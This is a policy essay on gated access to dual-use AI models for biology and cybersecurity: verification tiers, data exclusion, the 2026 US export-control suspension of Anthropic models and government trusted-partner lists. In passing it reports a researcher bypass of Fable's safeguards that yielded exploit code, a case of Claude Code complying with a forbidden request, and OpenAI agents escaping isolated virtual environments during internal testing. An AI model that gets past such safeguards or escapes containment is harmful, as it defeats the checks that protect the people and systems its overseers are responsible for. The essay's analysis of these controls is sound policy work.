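A professional biologist would have noticed much less improvement. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and so wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In November Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks. As Anthropic removes the blocks on patients and students, scientists will receive a larger share of the remaining blocks, which an average such as Wybitul's 0.85 percent of queries doesn't show.

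Opus 5 answers the blocked requests, so a biologist loses some answer quality but can often continue. The switch can still cause problems in a long project. IntuitionLabs explains that text in a connected file or a search result can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing sensitive. A scientist who runs the same analysis twice might therefore get answers from two different models. Claude labels each answer with the model that wrote it, and users can set the conversation to pause instead of switching models. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model answered each request.

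pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers at the launch of Fable 5, when they learned that it would redirect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. These accounts show that the blocks annoy people, but they don't measure how much research the blocks delay. Measuring that would require comparing similar laboratories with and without access, or at least counting the projects that researchers abandoned or moved to another model.

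The benefits of access are also uncertain. Axios noted in April that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had completed phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval. Models can save researchers time in many other ways, but speeding up computer analysis won't bring a treatment to patients much sooner if the clinical trial takes years.

Loosening a filter can also let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions. IntuitionLabs cites an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which the safeguards refused 94.2 percent of hazardous prompts. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the safeguards are strong enough, because that also depends on which prompts got through and whether an attacker could reliably repeat the success.

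### Leaving the data out or restricting access to it

A developer can avoid vetting users by making a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, which it built with several partners and released in 2025. The model can predict the effects of mutations and generate new DNA sequences. Its developers trained it on DNA sequences instead of text, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and published the weights for anyone to download.

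This approach suits an open-weight model, whose developer can't check users or monitor what they do. It also gives researchers everywhere the same access, since nobody needs a recognised employer or certificate. But honest virologists, including those working on vaccines, get the same weakened model as everyone else and have no way to unlock the missing capabilities.

Developers can also filter out a class of genomes more easily than a class of ideas, because databases label each genome with the organism it came from. Ordinary text has no such labels, and harmful and harmless biology overlap so much that removing all the risky material would damage the general models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell for medical and scientific work.

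Tests in 2025 found that people who have a model's weights can restore at least some of the capability lost through data exclusion by training the model further on the excluded kind of data. Exclusion therefore protects best when the developer keeps the weights, but that developer can also verify users and monitor what they do. Exclusion still makes an open model harder to misuse, because an attacker needs suitable data and some skill at training models.

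The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has proposed managed access for specialised biological models. Low-risk tools would stay widely available, and developers would vet the users of riskier ones. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-Rosalind follow a similar principle. A specialised model is easier to restrict than a general one because nearly everyone who wants it works in the field.

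Managed access is harder to apply to the many specialised models built by academic groups, which normally publish their work so that others can test and extend it. OpenAI has staff to review applications and servers to host its model. A university laboratory may have neither, and its funding may end a year after it releases a tool. Managed access to these models would probably need a shared service that vets users for many developers and hosts the riskiest tools.

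Restrictions could also apply earlier, to the models' training data. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists from several countries had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. Such controls could affect every developer, including those who publish their models' weights and those who would never set up a verification programme. They would also make it harder for an attacker to restore a capability that a developer had left out, since the attacker would need the same data.

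Controls on data work best for unpublished data, because data already on public servers have been copied many times and nobody can recall the copies. Restricting new data also causes problems during an outbreak, when laboratories need to share sequences quickly with colleagues they may never have met. The controls would need a fast way to admit those colleagues, and whoever ran them would have to judge institutions and purposes in the same way that OpenAI and Anthropic now judge those of their customers.

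## When the government decides who gets access

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves who could use their most capable cybersecurity models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to choose their early users together with officials. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that people were already using.

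Federal officials were already testing models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose partnerships date from 2024. Testing helps officials understand a model's risks, but it does not by itself give them a say in who may use it.

### The executive order of June 2026

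In late May, the White House abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the final Executive Order 14409, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

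Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to anyone else. It can then work with the government to select "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also requires the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

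The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the order. But this limit applies only to that section, and the order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

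Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received a government order on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

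The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The default tier doesn't require the kind of identity check that would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

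The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a report of a minor problem.

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing at the time. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report relayed by GovConWire. More than 100 security experts signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the shutdown. KIRO 7 quotes them as calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". This weakens the case for the shutdown, because attackers could use other models, but it also suggests that defenders could have used other models for much of their work while Mythos was unavailable.

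Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic restored their access | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others to follow | The public |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

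The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The dispute therefore left the public with a stricter default tier, even though Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

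After the department lifted the controls, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to give Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. But it was still working with the government on when they could have it, so in practice officials still had influence over the list.

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an export order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, which would be a much larger role. OpenAI called the arrangement short-term and released the model more widely in the following weeks.

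### Is using a model an export?

The government restricted Anthropic's models by treating access to them as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose such a requirement by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, without public rulemaking.

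American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt qualifies, because a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can use those answers to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It is therefore hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable an export.

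Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be less necessary if the department already had that power.

Another problem is that the order covered foreign nationals from every country, while the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds has no precedent.

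Opinion on the decision was divided. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considered the likely legal basis at least plausible on its face, though it commented before the actual basis was public. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

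The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a court may never settle the question. That leaves other developers unsure whether the department could impose similar controls on them. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on more practical grounds that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. A model is software, with no serial number that officials could use to track it as they would a machine.

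### The trusted partner list

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says that, according to CNBC's source, the government would approve partners through Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said participation was voluntary. The White House (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a system for receiving and patching flaws, so the claim that it also controls access rests on anonymous sources.

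Officials finished the voluntary framework and went through it with leading AI companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained some details from people who had attended briefings:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models.
- During the government's 30-day review, employees have only limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
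- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

It was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether a foreign government could become one. The organisations approved for Mythos 5 in June give some idea of whom the government favours, but that approval was an exemption from export controls on one model, and the permanent list of partners may be quite different.

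CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies can read what evidence they have to provide for access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's programmes, but they can't tell whether they qualify as trusted partners or what they would have to change.

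The government has a narrower role in Anthropic's Specialized Access, where it reviews applications with the company. It is unclear whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. Either role could be useful, because an intelligence agency may know that a company that seems legitimate is a front for a foreign state. Anthropic decides on the lower tiers itself, so the joint review affects only a small part of the programme.

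### Arguments for a public gatekeeper

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, argues that developers design their access programmes without a full view of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence about attackers and knows which systems its agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. That knowledge could improve decisions about whom to exclude and which defenders need a model first.

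A public body may also have a better claim to decide. Anthropic wrote in its statement on the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that the June order met none of those conditions. This is a strong argument for legislation, but not for an unpublished list that officials can change at will.

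The government can also reach organisations that would never apply to an AI company for access. But a small water utility may have nobody who can use a model, so inviting it would do little. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers have concentrated on giving access, while defenders also need money, expertise and help fixing the vulnerabilities they find. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and a hospital can't shut down its systems to install every patch.

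They propose that the administration:

- **Negotiate access.** An interagency task force would identify the defenders that matter most to national security. Federal officials would then make agreements with developers so that agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators get both the strongest models and cheaper ones.
- **Secure the government's own software.** Agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in programs written for the government, which Glasswing doesn't cover.
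- **Help defenders automate.** Agencies would test AI systems for penetration testing, set standards for using them, and work with operators on protections for machines that can't be patched.

Under this plan, the government would mainly negotiate on behalf of defenders, while the companies' programmes continued. An organisation that officials overlooked could still apply to a developer, so the plan would avoid much of the danger of a single gatekeeper. It would cost more than compiling a list, but the memo gives no estimate of how much.

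### Arguments against one

Most critics object to the secrecy. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about it, and Combs quotes John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who warned of powerful technology controlled by a few "without democratic transparency and accountability". Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. It is much harder to see why the criteria for trusted partners need to be secret.

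The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It recommends that independent, government-funded research centres assess the standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. This seems a sensible compromise, although an extra assessor would add time and cost.

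Secrecy makes favouritism harder to rule out. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raises the worry that companies might need to be on the administration's side to get early access. Anthropic had some reason for concern, because the Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. But officials also asked its rival OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that they weren't simply punishing Anthropic. Without published criteria, neither a rejected company nor an honest official can show whether the rejection was fair.

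Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the export controls showed developers what "voluntary" meant, citing OpenAI's limited release two weeks later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Developers may still legally decline to take part, but they now have to consider how the government might respond.

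Delay is another drawback. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite an estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If the government uses all 30 days of its review, between a seventh and a third of that lead passes before any outside defender gets the model. Officials can use the time to test it and perhaps to secure their own systems, but a commercial software maker can't start fixing its products. David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, made a similar complaint in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, he wrote that other countries wouldn't follow American rules and that "this is how you lose the AI race."

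### Foreign defenders and other governments

Ten days before the shutdown, Anthropic had opened Glasswing to many more foreign organisations. When access returned, American organisations got it first. This order makes sense if the government's main duty is to protect American infrastructure, but American networks also run on foreign products. If Samsung, one of the new members, has to wait for a model, fixes will also reach its American customers later.

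Some foreign public bodies have arranged access with the companies directly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch, ENISA and NATO joined Glasswing, and Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to find flaws. American officials can still interrupt this access, as they did for every foreign user of Mythos 5 with the June order. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a body such as the AI Security Institute could lose the chance to find problems before a model is released.

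## Who uses the tiers, for what, and who is left out

Officials now influence some of the lists, but OpenAI and Anthropic still run the programmes and hold nearly all the records of how people use them. The table compares the main cases.

| Programme | What unlocks the capability | Who may apply | What enforces the lock | What the developer monitors | Published figures on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
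| GPT-2, 2019 | Invitation, then time | Nobody, since OpenAI chose its partners | OpenAI kept the weights | Public signs of misuse | Four research partners |
| GPT-3 API, 2020–21 | Waiting list, then product review | Developers | OpenAI's servers | Requests to the API | Over 300 applications, 4.5 billion words a day |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Verification | Individuals and organisations | Safeguards outside the model | Prompts and account behaviour | "Thousands" of people across Daybreak |
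| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Further approval | Individuals and organisations | Separate, more permissive models | The same, with closer supervision | Some customers' names and flaws found |
| Anthropic Project Glasswing | Mostly invitation | Open-source maintainers | Anthropic withheld the whole model | Stored prompts, from June 2026 | About 200 members, at least 129,000 flaws |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Verification, by tier | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all | Classifiers | Stored prompts, with some exemptions | Tests of the safeguards |
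| Biology programmes of both companies | Application or invitation | Organisations | Classifiers and the model's training | Use, partly through the customer's own staff | Anthropic's first participants enrolled by August 2026 |

In 2021, OpenAI reported how many applications and developers used GPT-3 and how much text it produced each day. OpenAI's later posts about Daybreak gave less information about use.

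### How many people have access

Project Glasswing has the clearest membership figure, about 200 organisations. In April OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and in November, according to The Vanguard USA, it said that "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak. OpenAI's figures are too vague to show whether membership grew between those dates.

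The Cyber Verification Program has no official public list of members, according to *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, an announcement by a security company accepted into the program. Secure.com compiled its own list of firms that had announced their acceptance. The firms came from seven parts of the security industry, especially application security and exposure management (working out which weaknesses an attacker could reach). Secure.com acknowledges that this pattern may reflect who chose to announce. The list probably overstates security vendors' share of members, because vendors can attract customers by announcing their acceptance, while a hospital, for example, has little to gain from it.

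Demand seems to exceed what reviewers can handle. High demand has slowed Anthropic's Red Team reviews, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Neither source gives the number of applications.

A few people have written about how long they waited for approval. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on application security, describes how Claude blocked its author's research in the morning and Anthropic approved the author that afternoon. At the time, the programme had only one level of access. People whom Anthropic rejected or kept waiting are also less likely to publish an account like this one.

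Four basic figures are missing from OpenAI's posts of February, April and August and from Anthropic's programme page:

- how many people and organisations applied
- what share the company rejected
- how long applicants actually waited
- what share of approved users make use of the unlocked capability

A count of approved users is a poor substitute for the last of these. After approval, an administrator on Anthropic's Enterprise plan must still assign access, while everyone in an organisation on a Team plan gets it automatically. A count of people with access would therefore omit approved companies that never assigned it, and include employees, such as accountants, who will never analyse malware.

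### What people do with the access

Most published examples involve finding flaws, and some of the most detailed come from the developers' own staff. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to attack its own model-training systems. Agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI also used the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, three critical flaws in a popular database, and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system.

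Security vendors describe more routine research. Secure.com's researchers use Claude to judge whether an attacker could exploit a known flaw in a particular setup, because a company with thousands of reported flaws needs to know which to fix first. Escape, another vendor, announced on successive days that it had joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. It gives the example of finding a faulty permission check and proving it was exploitable.

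The vendors wrote these announcements partly to attract customers, so they are better evidence of intended use than of results. Much less is public about the everyday work that the lower tiers are mainly for, such as investigating incidents and analysing malware, because a security team that uses Claude to understand a suspicious file has no discovery to announce.

### Flaws found, blocked requests and misuse

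OpenAI and Anthropic publish many results, but few of them show whether approved users behave well.

Counts of flaws measure how useful a model is to people who report what they find. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the 948 Linux flaws in OpenAI's November results were previously unknown, but warns that independent verification is limited. Even if every finding is real, the count would not help identify dishonest customers, because they would keep the flaws they found secret.

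Tests of blocked requests, such as Anthropic's trials with Opus 5.5, measure what a user can do in each tier. The developers' own testers send the requests, so the results don't show what customers do.

Evidence of misuse by approved users would have to come from other records: accounts that the developer suspended, access that somebody stole, shared or resold, and attacks that investigators traced to an approved customer. Some known incidents come close:

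- The operators of GTG-1002 lied about their employer in 2025, before either company's large verification programmes existed.
- The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks.
- The life scientists who hid the purpose of their work from Claude used it through another company's platform, and may not have intended any harm.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, written by an approved user, reports that Claude Code still complied with a kind of request that Anthropic forbids to everyone. This is evidence that the block is unreliable, but not evidence of an attack.

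None of these incidents involves a verified customer who used unlocked access to attack someone. In November OpenAI said it was "seeing more attempts" to use its models for harm, according to International Business Times Australia. In the quoted statement, OpenAI didn't specify whether the attempts came from approved customers, failed applicants or the general public.

Misuse of Daybreak Red and Anthropic's upper tiers could have gone unreported. Prompts alone may not reveal it, since they rarely show whether the target agreed to a test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI planned to closely monitor and supervise organisations in Daybreak Red, and OpenAI has since added monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation. That monitoring should catch an employee who strays from an agreed test, but it would be less effective against a customer who lied about the agreement from the start.

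Victims may not be able to help either. Exploit code doesn't usually show which model wrote it, so a company can investigate an attack thoroughly without learning that Claude or GPT-6 Cyber was involved. The programmes are also only months old, and a victim can take that long to discover a careful intrusion.

A developer also has reasons to keep a case quiet, since disclosing it would embarrass the company and might lead a victim to sue. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case, so it seems wrong to assume it would hide another one. But outsiders have no way to check, and a programme with few malicious applicants could have a clean record even if its vetting was poor. A clean record would be better evidence against widespread abuse, because somebody would be more likely to trace an attack to its source if there were many victims.

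### Independent researchers, small firms and foreign defenders

Independent researchers can, in principle, qualify for more access from OpenAI than from Anthropic. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, while OpenAI's August post says approved individuals can use Daybreak Blue or Red. But all the publicly named early customers of GPT-6 Cyber are organisations, and OpenAI hasn't reported how many individuals it has accepted into Red.

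Cost can also exclude people who would pass the checks. Free Claude accounts aren't eligible for Anthropic's programme, and approved users on the Pro plan can use Mythos only if they buy extra credits. A volunteer who maintains open-source software might get approval but be unable to afford a thorough scan. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security is intended for organisations, so an individual maintainer would probably benefit only through one of them.

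Small companies can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but a large company is more likely to have the required security controls already. The R Street Institute, which wants the market to determine access, argues that large firms can also more easily afford lawyers and lobbyists to win favour with officials. It noted in June that many early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber were also in Project Glasswing. In November, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all Glasswing launch partners, were among the early customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

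Some of this overlap is reasonable, since fixes in widely used products protect more people. But the overlap also means a second programme adds fewer new defenders than it has members.

Defenders outside the United States face the additional risk that American officials will cut them off, as they did in June. Officials also help review every application for Specialized Access, which could discourage a power company abroad from describing the weak points of its grid.

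Anthropic's lower tiers seem less tied to one country. The company accepts passports and national identity cards, and a testing firm can qualify if it was recently credited with finding a published flaw, a credit that researchers anywhere can earn. Anthropic said in June that it intended to keep adding organisations abroad. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to partners in allied democracies over time. That would still leave out a hospital in a country that is not an American ally, even though it may run the same software as one in Ohio.

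R Street also argues that restricting the best models does little to stop attackers. It cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells tools for fixing flaws. Aisle gave eight open-weight models the code containing a flaw Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight detected it. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens.

Excluded defenders could use the same cheap models, but Aisle's test was easier than the task Mythos had faced. Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, whereas an attacker or defender usually has to find the flaw in a large program. Excluded defenders therefore probably lose something, but the test doesn't measure how much.

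### Are OpenAI and Anthropic kingmakers?

Axios called the two companies kingmakers because they help decide which security firms can use the best models. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. A firm that gets a model six months before its rivals could improve its products and win their customers.

OpenAI replies that it doesn't want to choose the winners. In its cybersecurity action plan, it argued against limiting capable models to very few partners, since attackers will use whatever tools they can get. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has shifted from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI says it prefers objective criteria such as identity checks. Anthropic now publishes a list of the evidence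 it requires and accepts individuals in its lowest tier.

This is a good answer for the lower tiers. Anyone who passes the identity check and does real security work has a reasonable chance of joining, and a company gains little advantage over its rivals if they can all get the same access.

That answer is weaker for the upper tiers, where access is worth more. OpenAI selected the Red customers who got GPT-6 Cyber first. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements for Red Team Access doesn't guarantee approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply, but the programme page lists no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Some discretion is necessary, because a criminal could otherwise learn exactly which documents to produce, but an honest applicant could still lose a contract because of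 a mistaken decision.

The companies also sell their own security tools, Claude Security and Codex Security, so they review applications from firms whose products may compete with theirs. An independent reviewer could check a sample of their decisions without revealing the applicants' secrets.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expanded programme for security companies that build OpenAI's models into their products, and Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Through these products, a small hospital that would otherwise be excluded can benefit from a restricted model without applying for access or employing anyone who knows how to use it. But these arrangements also strengthen the vendors that OpenAI and Anthropic approve, which can make the kingmaker problem worse.

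Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting approved companies apply to offer defensive products that run on Claude, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. This should make the market fairer if Anthropic applies the same standard to start-ups and established vendors.

Approval can also become a selling point. Secure.com calls its acceptance "an independent verification of how we operate", though it adds that acceptance doesn't prove one product is better than another. Anthropic checked whether the company should have dual-use access, which is a much narrower question than whether its products are good. Without an official list, customers can't easily confirm that a vendor is in the programme or find out if Anthropic has removed it.

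Axios said in June to watch whether companies with access would begin building products that others couldn't match. That would be hard to establish even with sales figures, because the companies that got access first were already among the largest. A fairer comparison would use similar firms that applied at about the same time but that Anthropic approved months apart.

### Access without staff or time to patch

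In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that defenders need more than access. In 2025 they coined the term "differential access" and proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three later joined Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon still think restricting a model can give defenders useful time, but they estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by only about eight months. The restriction achieves little if defenders don't fix their systems in that time.

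Hospitals, utilities and port authorities are in a particularly difficult position because many depend on old systems, and they compete for security staff with banks that pay more. They could get by with weak security while skilled attackers were scarce and had other targets, but AI may make attacks easy enough that attackers no longer have to choose between targets. A hospital with access to Mythos still needs somebody to check what the model finds and test each patch before installing it. Testing takes time, but skipping it can be dangerous. A faulty CrowdStrike update severely disrupted airports in 2024.

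Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to lead a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines:

- **Choose whom to help first.** Officials could start with cloud and security companies that serve many customers, or with energy, water, transport and communication systems whose failure would do the most harm.
- **Build usable tools.** National laboratories would provide simulated copies of industrial control systems, so that developers could test tools without endangering a real water plant. Operators would then help improve them.
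- **Send people.** Engineers would work inside organisations that can't afford their own and help them install and use the tools.

The second step has a precedent in the work of ARPA-H, an American health research agency that is investing over $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

Glasswing's results support the basic argument, since Anthropic reported open-source flaws much faster than maintainers could patch them. But this is only indirect evidence about hospitals, which mostly install patches written by others. A useful test would give models to one group of hospitals and both models and engineers to another, then compare how many known flaws remained after six months.

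R Street agrees that access is too narrow but would leave the solution to the market. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market would reach the weakest organisations, because they are a small and fragmented group of customers with little money. Vendors can reach some of these organisations by adding Mythos or GPT models to products their staff already use, which may be enough for a hospital with a competent IT department but won't be enough for a utility where nobody has time to read the alerts.

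### What a developer would have to publish

An outsider who wanted to judge one of these programmes would need figures for each tier, over a stated period:

- **Applications and decisions.** The number of applicants, the number approved, and the main reasons for rejection, with separate figures for individuals, small firms and applicants from each region.
- **Waiting times.** The typical wait and the wait for the slowest tenth of applicants, including people whose cases are still open.
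- **Use.** How many approved users were active each month, which kinds of work they did, and how often the safeguards still blocked permitted work.
- **Misuse.** How many accounts the developer suspended, whether the cause was theft, sharing, resale or deliberate abuse, and how long the misuse lasted before the developer noticed.
- **Monitoring.** What share of use the developer could review, and how much took place under zero data retention.
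- **Results for defenders.** How many flaws users fixed, as well as how many they found.

Some of these figures are ambiguous on their own. Suppose one developer suspends 40 of its 2,000 approved accounts for misuse and another suspends none of its 2,000. The first may have admitted more criminals, or it may have caught criminals the second missed. A high rejection rate can mean that many attackers applied or that honest people found the form confusing.

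Tests by outsiders would help distinguish these explanations. With the developer's consent, a testing organisation could submit fake applications and count how many are approved, then use the approved accounts to imitate attackers and measure how quickly the developer notices. Anthropic already pays outsiders to attack its classifiers in a bug bounty, and these tests would extend that approach to its reviewers and monitors.

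Publishing the exact warning signs that led to each suspension would teach attackers what to avoid, and naming rejected applicants could harm honest people. Publishing totals a few months late would carry much less risk. For a very small tier, the developer could publish ranges, or let an independent auditor examine the records and report whether the developer's claims are accurate.

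## How far a gate lowers misuse when the worst uses are rare

Developers don't publish how many malicious people apply for access or how many of them get it, so outsiders can't measure how much harm a gate prevents. They can still calculate what a gate of a given quality would do. Misuse exposure is the product of four numbers:

**Misuse exposure = malicious users who get through × attempts by each × chance of success × harm per success**

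Suppose 20 criminals want a model that writes exploits. Each would attack 50 companies a year, succeed one time in ten, and do $200,000 of damage per success. (The inputs in this and later examples are invented, except where a source is named.) If all 20 get access, the expected damage is 20 × 50 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $20 million a year. If verification stops 19 of them, it falls to $1 million. If the developer then notices the last criminal and bans him after ten attacks, it falls to $200,000.

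The four numbers also affect one another. A more capable model raises the chance of success and may attract more dangerous users. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* points out that a state can hire its own experts, so it gains little from attacking the safeguards of a model that is only as good as they are. It gains much more once the model is better than anyone it could hire.

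Verification also doesn't stop all attackers equally well. Suppose 100 malicious people or groups apply, and all but two of them are opportunists:

| | Opportunists | Well-funded groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 98 | 2 |
| Share the check stops | 99% | 50% |
| Harm by each one with access | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm with no check | 98 | 2,000 |
| Expected harm with the check | about 1 | 1,000 |

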